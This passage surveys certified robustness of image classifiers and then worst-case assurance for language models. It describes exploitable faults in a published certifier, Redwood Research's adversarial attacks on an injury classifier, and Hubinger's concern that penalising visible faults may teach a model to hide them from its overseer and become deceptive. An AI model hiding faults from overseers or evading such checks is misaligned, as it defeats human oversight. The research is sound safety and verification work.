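The last network comes from Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, who added eight wide orthogonal layers to LiResNet. They also varied how they used the generated images. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a better diffusion model added half a point. Discarding the 20% of images that a classifier found hardest to match to their intended class added 0.4 points, or 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often draws the wrong class. The mixture mattered more:

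| Real share of each batch | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 76.5% |
| 33% | 77.1% |
| 25% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 75.4% |

Training only on generated images did worse than training on any of the mixtures, because the network overfitted, but it still did six points better than training only on real images. The classifier that filtered the images had been pretrained on 940 million outside photographs, so these results partly depend on data from outside CIFAR-10. The filter helped so little on CIFAR-10, though, that the outside data hardly affects the comparison.

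LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy of these networks. A version with 512 million weights, trained with the same filtered images, certifies 81.7% of test images at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, with 92.7% clean accuracy. For the 256-million-weight version, generated images added 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255, so they helped most at the largest radius, where certification is hardest. They also made larger networks useful on this small dataset. With real CIFAR-10 images alone, Hu and colleagues had seen certified accuracy fall beyond 256 million weights. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points at 36/255 and by less than a point at the other two radii.

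Generated images also help on ImageNet, even though it already has over a million real images. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%. This BRONet has 86 million weights and slightly outperforms a billion-weight LipNeXt trained only on real images.

### Why the images help

Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify. Training accuracy rises faster on generated images than on real ones. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot change its scores abruptly, so it has trouble fitting unusual images and images close to a decision boundary, and uses much of its capacity on them. Adding easy images leaves more capacity for keeping the boundaries away from typical images. An ordinary network can fit the hard images and learns from them, which may be why adding too many generated images can lower its accuracy.

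The results of Altstidl and colleagues suggest instead that generated images mainly prevent overfitting, as they do in adversarial training. The team measured each network's generalisation gap, the difference between its clean accuracy on training images and on test images. Within each design, the networks with the largest gaps on real data gained the most certified accuracy from generated data. If Hu and colleagues were right, the networks with small gaps should have gained the most, because a network that struggles to fit its training images has a small gap. Generated data also removed most of the gap, whatever the size of the pool.

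Preventing overfitting would also explain why the number of generated images hardly mattered. The largest LOT network certified 68.93% of images with one million generated images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Certified accuracy had therefore levelled off by the first million, although Brau and colleagues write that it rises steadily with the number of generated images. Longer training made more difference, as going from 200 to 600 epochs raised the same network's certified accuracy from 67.47% to 69.05% with five million generated images, though it brought no improvement with real images alone.

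Training one network on 50,000 generated images and another on 50,000 real ones would distinguish between the two explanations. The first network should be more robust if generated images help because they are easy, but not if they help because there are so many of them.

The generated images also help different networks in different ways. SortNet's certified radii grew while its clean accuracy barely changed, whereas LOT classified more images correctly with about the same radii.

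### How far more data could go

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the amount of data is what limits certified accuracy most. They trained certifiable networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets so that every run used the same compute. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More compute on the same images added much less.

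They then added up to a million of Wang and colleagues' generated images. Certified accuracy continued to rise, but the gains shrank when the network stayed the same size. By a rough calculation, generated images help much less than real ones. Going from 50,000 images to about a million is more than four doublings, which would add over 20 points if the images were real and the rule held. CHORD LiResNet gained 8.9 points from about a million generated images, the same gain the rule would give for some 120,000 extra real ones. The rule comes from less accurate networks, and gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so this calculation probably underestimates how much the generated images help.

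Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the size of the input. (Schmidt and colleagues' example needed only about the square root.) Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ turns them into the label. The last number gives the label away, but only faintly:

$$y = \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}), \qquad x_d = \delta\,y$$

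with δ small. An ordinary classifier reads the sign of the last number and is always right. An attacker can set that number to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to know φ. A perfect robust classifier exists, because small changes to the other numbers don't alter their signs. But if φ could be any rule at all, seeing the label for one pattern of signs reveals nothing about the others. With 23 numbers per input there are about 4.2 million patterns, and 50,000 training examples cover just over 1% of them. On the rest, any learner can only guess, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

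Photographs are less difficult than the example, since similar pictures usually have the same label, but they share one feature with it. Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary, from the most variation to the least. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 directions contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only those directions was right 85% of the time. A robust network can't rely on such faint signals, because a small change to the image can erase them. When the team kept these directions and the 16 with the most variation but removed those in between, ordinary accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, and certified accuracy fell from 62% to 35%.

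They tentatively explain why each doubling adds a similar amount. The distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks roughly as n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training images, so doubling n brings the nearest one only about 2.4% closer. Bringing it within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. This isn't a limit on certified accuracy, because a network can do better than comparing images with their nearest neighbours.

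### The gap between tested and proved robustness

The first two rows of this table compare a leading adversarially trained network with a leading certifiable one. The other rows compare attack results with certified results on a single network. All figures are for CIFAR-10. The attacks use AutoAttack, and the certificates are deterministic.

| Radius | Networks | After attack | Certified | Gap in points |
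|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' largest; SortNet | 73.71% | 41.78% | 31.9 |
| ℓ2 128/255 | Wang and colleagues' largest; CHORD LiResNet | 84.86% | 52.2% | 32.7 |
| ℓ2 36/255 | CHORD LiResNet | 82.3% | 78.1% | 4.2 |
| ℓ2 72/255 | CHORD LiResNet | 76.4% | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| ℓ2 108/255 | CHORD LiResNet | 69.6% | 53.5% | 16.1 |

(The certified figure in the second row is for a radius of 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255.)

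At 8/255, Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has since raised accuracy under attack to 74.97%. Certified accuracy has risen less. In a comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, SortNet still ranks first with its original 40.39%. At the ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the gap is smaller if a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable, because Carlini and colleagues' smoothing system certified 63.8% without outside data.

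At 8/255, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy has widened, although Altstidl and colleagues hoped generated data would narrow it. When trained without generated images, Gowal and colleagues' largest network classified 57.14% of images correctly under attack, about 17 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The difference is now about 32 points. Larger networks and longer training account for part of the increase, but generated images have also helped adversarial training more than certified training. Huang and colleagues note that certifiable networks are often less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones, especially those trained on diffusion images.

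### A gap within a network and a gap between networks

When accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy, either the proof method is too weak for the network or the certifiable network is less robust to begin with. AD-CERT, the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, makes it possible to separate the two, because the adversarially trained teacher and the certifiable student have the same seven-layer design. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their results were:

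| | Clean | After attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teacher survives attack on 42% of images, but almost none of that robustness can be proved, so the gap between the two measures is about as large as it could be. The "about 0%" is a loose estimate, because the team tried to prove robustness on only the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. If a quarter of all images were provable, a sample of ten would still have a 6% chance of containing none.

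In the student, the gap has shrunk to 0.85 points. Its true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a perfect verifier could add less than a point. However, the student's accuracy is five points lower than the teacher's under attack and 20 points lower on clean images. The trade-off is better at smaller radii. At 2/255, the student loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy and 4 points under attack, while robustness becomes provable on 65.08% of images.

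As far as attacks can show, the teacher is robust on 41.99% of images at 8/255, almost the same share as SortNet can certify. The teacher is a small adversarially trained network that used no generated images. Most of the 32-point gap at this radius is therefore between the teacher and Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which is far larger and was trained with 300 million generated images. No comparable way to benefit from size and data has been found for certified training at this radius.

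With ℓ2 perturbations, the gap is more evenly split. At a radius of 108/255, CHORD LiResNet's accuracy under attack is 16 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues' network is at least 15 points more accurate under attack than CHORD LiResNet, even at a slightly larger radius.

### What holds certified accuracy back

**Loose bounds** explain nearly all of the gap in the teacher and up to 16 points in CHORD LiResNet, whose certificate assumes that the scores change as fast as the Lipschitz constant allows everywhere around an image. In the AD-CERT student they directly explain less than a point, but they also do harm during training, because the student has to become a network on which loose bounds work. Melis and colleagues ran the same distillation without the interval bounds, using a slightly more accurate teacher. That student had 77.08% clean accuracy and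 survived attack on 41.64% of images. The 20-point drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from including the bounds in the loss, not from distillation or the size of the network.

Mao and colleagues showed that networks trained on interval bounds lose flexibility. For Lipschitz networks, the evidence conflicts. Hu and colleagues argue that these networks are too limited even to overfit small datasets, and a simpler form of their eight extra layers raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%. Prach and Lampert, however, trained a certifiable network for 3,000 epochs until it certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, though it did much worse on test images. They also trained one design with two settings of the loss. One gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.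 The design therefore allowed both high accuracy and certification, but not together on new images.

These findings can be reconciled if larger networks help only when there is enough data to train them. Prach and Lampert claim only that capacity is sufficient for the data available now, and they expect larger networks to help once there is more data. Hu and colleagues added their layers to a network that was already training on generated images. In the LipNeXt experiments on CIFAR-10, going beyond 256 million weights raised certified accuracy only with generated data. On ImageNet, which has far more real images, going from one billion to two billion weights raised it without generated data.

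**Hard optimisation** is an obstacle at ℓ∞ radii, as the poor results of training with tight bounds showed, but it seems to matter less for ℓ2 networks. Hu and colleagues tried seven ways of limiting the sensitivity of the added layers, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 75.4% to 78.1%. Altstidl and colleagues found that a different learning-rate schedule, dropout setting or random seed can shift the result by half a point to a point. Differences of this size can change which method ranks first, but they are far too small to explain a gap of 30 points.

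**Too little data** is the best-supported cause for ℓ2 networks, which gained 3 to 9 points from generated images at the smallest radius and more at larger ones. At ℓ∞ 8/255, generated images added only 2 to 3 points. The shortage better explains why certified accuracy falls short of human performance than why adversarial training is ahead, since certified and adversarial training start from the same 50,000 photographs.

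For that radius, the restrictions that make a network's robustness provable look like the main cause, but nobody has ruled out that the networks are too small. Altstidl and colleagues wanted to test larger versions of SortNet and the ℓ∞-distance network but found that the experiments would take too much computation, which for these designs grows with the square of their width.

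## What a certificate does not cover

A certified accuracy of 70% at a radius of 36/255 applies to one network, one set of test images and one kind of change. Before relying on such a figure, a user has to know what it implies for other inputs and other kinds of change, and whether the certifier that produced it works correctly.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Brau and colleagues point out that if a certified answer is wrong, the network is guaranteed to stay wrong everywhere within the radius. Certified accuracy does not count such images, but identifying them requires true labels, which nobody has once the network is in use.

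The difference can be large. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports both shares for three networks. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Certificates on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% |
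| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% |

On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the network's certificates are for wrong answers. A certificate is still some evidence that an answer is right, because the network is wrong on about 60% of the images it cannot certify.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the input. An attacker may push an image far enough past the decision boundary that the altered image earns its own certificate.

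An attack can change the model's answer only if the attacker's change is larger than the certified radius of the altered image. Suppose that radius is 0.14. If the attacker moved the image by less than 0.14, the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same answer. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, rely on this when they recommend running the certifier on every input a system receives. A certificate of radius ε then guarantees that the unaltered input would have received the same answer, provided the attacker stayed within ε. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that real attackers will stay within the certified radius.

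A system can also withhold any answer it cannot certify, or pass the input to a person. The CIFAR-10 network in the table would then answer 46% of the time and be right on 78% of those answers. Cullen and colleagues add that only trusted people should see the certificates, because an attacker who knows the radius can skip searching inside it.

### Changes outside the threat model

A certificate for one norm may give little protection under another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the usual 36/255.

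Shifting the picture is much further outside the threat model. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels that is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 96 colour values by their full range. That is an ℓ2 change of about 9.8, or 69 times the usual radius. A person would hardly notice the shift, but no certificate described so far covers it.

A certifier can cover rotations by treating the angle as the input and proving that no angle in a permitted range changes the answer. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) names DeepG and GeoRobust as methods for changes with an explicit geometric formula. Weather and facial features have no such formula, so ApproxLine and GCERT describe them through a generative model. They certify a region of the model's latent space, the space of numerical codes from which it produces images. *Interpretable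 but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomized smoothing in the latent space, adding Gaussian noise to the code instead of the pixels. These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce, so a certificate for fog may not apply to real fog if the generator draws it badly.

All these methods require someone to choose the kind of change in advance. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) try to learn it from data instead. For each image, they find the 500 most similar images in a collection and measure how much these vary in different directions. They then add more noise in directions with more variation. If the variance in a direction is λ and the vote certifies a radius r, the certified region extends r√λ in that direction, so it is an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

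In one test, a classifier judged whether the people in 100 celebrity photographs were smiling. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the shaped noise and 45% with ordinary noise. The comparison favours the new method because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two cases, and because the team had not trained the classifier on noisy images, which ordinary smoothing needs.

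The guarantee covers an ellipsoid that has no width outside the 500 or so directions it was built from, so it excludes almost every ordinary pixel attack. The proof also assumes the noise keeps the same shape when the image changes. A program given the changed image would look up that image's neighbours and use differently shaped noise, so the certificate would not apply to its answer.

**Certified networks in bad weather.** A network can also be certified for small pixel changes and then used on pictures taken in fog. The theorem still holds for each foggy picture, but the network may certify fewer of them, or only at smaller radii. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured this for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption. The average certified radius, with wrong answers counted as zero, fell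 by up to 54% for the group containing brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow. Added noise, pixelation and compression reduced it much less.

Networks trained for ordinary robustness to corruption stayed accurate on these pictures, so the pictures were not too hard. The more likely cause is the Gaussian noise used in training, which varies from pixel to pixel, whereas fog changes a picture gradually over large areas. The team's remedy, FourierMix, breaks each training image down into waves, from broad to fine, and randomly changes their strength and position. It improved the guarantees on corrupted images by an average of 18.3% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with other methods.

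Networks trained with bounds show similarly mixed results. *CTBENCH* finds that certified training generally does better than ordinary training on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, but that both certified and adversarial training fail when the brightness changes. A high certified accuracy therefore cannot replace a test on real images from the new conditions.

### From the test set to new inputs

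Even without a change in conditions, certified accuracy is a measurement on a sample. Mangal and colleagues set out what it implies for new inputs. Let D be the distribution that the test images come from, and let an attacker alter each new image from D by up to ε. They prove that

$$\text{accuracy under any such attack} \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on } D$$

The proof assumes that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted change alters an image's true label. People had difficulty labelling some CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, which showed that the second assumption fails for those images.

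The test set gives only an estimate of the right-hand side. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, we can be 95% confident that the true figure is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one with 10,000 test images, or 12 points below with 100. Neither margin applies if the developers also used the test set to choose their settings, or if new images come from a different source.

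### How much depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the seed, stopping each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with up to five minutes per image.

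The verifier proved an average of 54.3% of the images robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Clean accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation in certified robustness reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are unconvincing.

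The warning is fair, but the comparison overstates the problem. It uses networks with ordinary training, whereas most of the criticised papers train networks to be certifiable. It also uses radii at which certified robustness falls steeply. On MNIST, the average dropped from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a difference of 0.001 in the radius a network can tolerate is enough to change its score by about 30 points.

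A better yardstick for networks trained to be certifiable is the variation of half a point to a point that Altstidl and colleagues found from changes such as a new seed. A gain of eight points is far larger than that, but AD-CERT's lead over the published CC-Dist results is not, so it makes sense to treat those two methods as tied.

A certificate for one network remains valid regardless of how networks trained from other seeds turn out. But Le and Cao argue that training ten networks and deploying the best amounts to tuning on the test set. They split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so some networks were in fact more robust than others. On the Mars pictures it was as low as 0.31, so much of the apparent advantage came from the choice of images. Anyone who selects a seed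 should certify the chosen network again on fresh images, and do the same after every retraining.

### Errors in the certifier

The proofs in earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. They also cite the 2025 verification competition, where the same query sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

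Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Tobler and colleagues set out to write a certifier for networks with a known Lipschitz constant and to prove the program itself correct. In the process, they found three exploitable faults in a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021.

**Some Lipschitz constants were too small.** The program used power iteration to estimate how much each layer can stretch an input. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and scales it back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 0.000000001 to the length before dividing. This is harmless for normal weights, but when the weights are very small, the added number dominates and the estimate comes out too low.

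To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified but could still be attacked successfully within that radius.

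To find the winning label's closest rival, the program removed every label whose score equalled the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no rival was left, and the program certified the answer at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for an input that gives every label the same score.

**Rounding to zero.** With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly zero, so the program certified every answer at every radius.

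The first and third faults require unusual weights, which are unlikely to arise in normal training but easy for a dishonest supplier to arrange. A buyer can guard against them by attacking the certified images, since one successful attack shows that the certifier is faulty.

Tobler and colleagues' own certifier rules out all three. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks a proof that the code does what its specification requires. It uses exact fractions, and it replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches a layer's true stretch from above. This method starts from the weights M₀ and computes

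$$M_{i+1} = M_i^\top M_i, \qquad \text{stretch of } M_0 \;\le\; \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}$$

where the F norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a layer that stretches one direction by 1 and the other by 0.5, the bound is 1.118 at the start, 1.015 after one iteration and 1.0005 after two. It never falls below the true value of 1, so stopping early makes certificates smaller but not false.

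On the three networks in the table above, certified accuracy was at most 0.22 points lower with the verified certifier than with the unverified program. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, after which each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. But the certifier handles only simple ReLU networks without convolutions or offsets, and the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy of 35.95% is less than half that of the best unverified systems at that radius. The proof also doesn't cover rounding errors in the network's scores, because it assumes that the network computes them exactly.

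### Guarantees under distribution shift

Ordinary certificates concern changes to one input at a time. Another kind of guarantee limits the average loss when the whole distribution of inputs changes. It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual one is the Wasserstein distance, which appeared earlier in a version for real and generated images. If c(z, z′) is the cost of turning example z into z′, the distance between distributions P and Q is

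$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big]$$

where the infimum picks the cheapest way M of pairing examples from P with examples from Q.

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the loss over every distribution within a distance ρ of the original one, P₀. For any price γ ≥ 0,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(Z)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,Z)\big\}\Big]$$

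The term inside the brackets represents an attack that can move an example any distance, with γ times the cost of the move subtracted from the loss. Training minimises this penalised loss and takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

When ρ limits the average squared distance that examples move, ρ = 0.04 allows a shift that moves every example by 0.2, and also one that moves one example in 25 by a full unit and leaves the rest unchanged. An ordinary certificate at radius 0.2 covers only the first shift. However, the Wasserstein bound limits only the average loss, not the loss on any single input.

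The bound is useful only if a program can find the attacker's true maximum. Sinha and colleagues ensure this by requiring a smooth loss and a large penalty weight γ. The penalty then curves downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards, so there is only one peak and gradient ascent finds it. ReLUs have a kink, which violates the smoothness condition, so the team uses smooth units instead. A large γ also means a small ρ, and the team claims only small to moderate robustness. Their version for classifiers allows shifts in the inputs but not in the labels. Applying the bound to new data also requires an allowance for estimating P₀ from a sample.

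Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, connect such guarantees to the Lipschitz bounds that certifiers already compute. Let R_P be the average loss under the training conditions and R_Q the average loss under the new ones. If the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of change in the scores, and the scores by at most L_f per unit of change in the input, then

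$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \rho\,L_\ell\,L_f$$

Here ρ bounds the unsquared Wasserstein distance. The proof pairs new inputs with old ones. Each pair's losses differ by at most L_ℓL_f times the distance between the inputs, and the average distance is at most ρ.

The work is theoretical, and its bound may be too loose to be useful for images. Suppose a new camera raises every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of its range. Each image moves by 0.1 × √3,072, so ρ is about 5.5. With both constants equal to 1, the bound adds 5.5 to a loss that the paper limits to between 0 and 1, so it does not rule out any possible loss.

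Both guarantees depend on knowing beforehand an upper limit on ρ and that the same input still has the same label. Estimating the limit requires samples from the new conditions, and Sinha and colleagues warn that such estimates can converge very slowly even in moderate dimensions. The labels can also change when the inputs don't. If a hospital changes its criteria for a diagnosis, the scans may look the same as before, so ρ is zero, but many of the model's answers are now wrong. The hospital cannot detect this from unlabelled scans. With enough labelled scans from the new conditions, it could measure the accuracy directly and would hardly need the bound.

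### Do small-norm certificates matter in practice?

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. An attacker can rotate the picture or use another norm. Even within the chosen norm, certified radii are often so small that they exclude changes people wouldn't notice. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions. They respond to the argument that some protection is better than none by saying that false confidence could cancel the benefit.

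Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences. They also report the complaint that the threat model is unrealistic, because real attackers can make large changes, such as wearing patterned glasses to fool face recognition, but often cannot control every pixel. They still consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a network that an invisible change can fool must be relying on something other than what the picture shows. They add that a norm gives a verifier something precise to check, while no one can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person". Norms also provide a test bed for other guarantees, such as certificates for rotations, which put a similar limit on the angle.

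The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how people will use it. The minimum-requirement argument supports rejecting a network that fails under small changes, but not trusting one that passes. It also supports robustness more than certificates, which at 8/255 lowered the distilled CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 20 points. Mangal and colleagues would answer that later attacks have often broken defences without proofs. That makes the loss of accuracy easier to justify where an attacker can alter the digital input directly, as with an uploaded file, than where the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign.

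## Worst-case assurance for language models

Certificates for image classifiers prove a precise statement, for example that no change smaller than ε can alter the answer. A similar statement is hard to find for language models because the size of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes a text's meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Testing every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Limiting the network's sensitivity is also difficult because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

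The property to prove is even less clear than the set of inputs, because "never do something catastrophic" can't be written as a formula. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, use a judge instead. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output by examining it, but can't examine every output once the system is in use. The system should do its ordinary task well on average and never produce an output the judge would call catastrophic.

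### Christiano's three routes and Shah's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for pursuing worst-case performance in 2018. He considered it one of the most likely places for AI safety to fail, since a powerful system that fails badly even once may do irreversible damage. He limited the goal to preventing malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do harm, and set aside failures of mere incompetence. He also assumed the model would have a more capable overseer who could recognise a malign failure. He saw three ways to make progress.

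The first is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically. Its weakness is that the search will always miss some failures. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The adversary would then find 23 failures in a year and only 27 in ten years, while the model would keep encountering situations that the adversary never tried.

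Verification would rule out all failures, but large models are hard to analyse and there is no specification to verify them against. Christiano thought the first difficulty might be manageable if trainers made the model easier to verify, as certified training does, and proved only a property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. For the second, he suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification for a fast model. He also suggested giving the adversary more power than any real attacker has. The triangle relaxation does this for image classifiers by allowing combinations of internal values that no real image produces. If this stronger adversary cannot cause a failure, no real attacker can. For a language model, the judge would also have to be able to assess these impossible cases.

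Transparency means examining a model's internal computations. Christiano argued that gradient descent can make part of a network capable only if that part does something during training. A malign failure that takes skill should therefore rely on parts of the network that are also active on ordinary training data, where an overseer could look for them.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that adversarial training, verification or transparency would provide a guarantee. Adversarial training has to find every way the model could fail, and even if it succeeded, nobody would have a strong argument that it had. Shah thought the lack of a specification was probably enough to rule out verification. Transparency might expose some failures, but probably nobody can show that it exposes all of them in a form people understand.

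Shah and Christiano also disagreed about how much computation a worst-case guarantee would require, and neither had measurements to settle the question. Shah expected it to need orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training does, especially in complex environments. Christiano replied that this depends on the property, and that verification might add little computation to training if the property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard.

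### Describing an input instead of producing it

In 2019 Evan Hubinger developed another of Christiano's ideas, relaxed adversarial training. Some dangerous inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to construct. Christiano gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. An adversary that can't factor the number will never produce such an input, but can still describe one.

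In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary therefore proposes a description α that may fit many inputs. Training penalises the model M by

$$L_M = P\big(x \text{ fits } \alpha\big)\cdot P\big(M \text{ fails on } x \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha\big)$$

where x is an input the model might meet in use. If a description fits one input in a million and the model would fail on half of those, the penalty is 0.0000005. The first factor stops the adversary from winning with situations that will almost never arise.

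In Hubinger's proposal, an overseer built from a more capable version of the model has to estimate both probabilities without running the model on an actual example. It does this by inspecting the model's internal workings, so the method depends on transparency. One objection is that penalising a model for looking unacceptable may teach it to hide its faults from the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He hoped that the penalty would only have to work until a model became deceptive, and that it could prevent deception by enforcing some simpler property.

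Hubinger also calculated how little ordinary testing can promise. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n independent inputs, and that beforehand every failure rate seemed equally likely. The probability of at least one failure on the next m inputs from the same source is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million successful tests, a system that answers a billion requests has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once. This estimate assumes that the requests come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker can easily make that assumption false.

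### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried adversarial training on a small version of the problem. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that introduced no injury to any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected any that it classified as describing an injury. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

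The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the examples that people judged injurious or safe:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the versions that still passed. This added 12,514 examples.
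3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a tool, which added 4,904 examples. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score, measured by the gradient. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an ordinary excerpt for every adversarial one it added. It then timed contractors as they looked for new failures.

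| Classifier | Time per failure, without the tool | Time per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure, with or without the tool, but made no visible difference on ordinary text. Of 2,447 injurious passages in a random test set, every version of the classifier missed two or three. The miss rate was low mainly because the system rejected any passage with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, which also excluded about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers still liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones, because the language model could generate a replacement for each rejected one.

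The random test produced too few failures to show an improvement. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%.

The team had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. It later wrote that it had fallen well short of this goal and that its first public account had been too positive. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to find a passage describing a blatant injury to which the final classifier gave an injury probability of 0.10%. The classifier had also hardly learned the adversarial examples, since at an ordinary threshold of 50% it passed more than 99% of the held-out passages written with the tool, although most of them described injuries.

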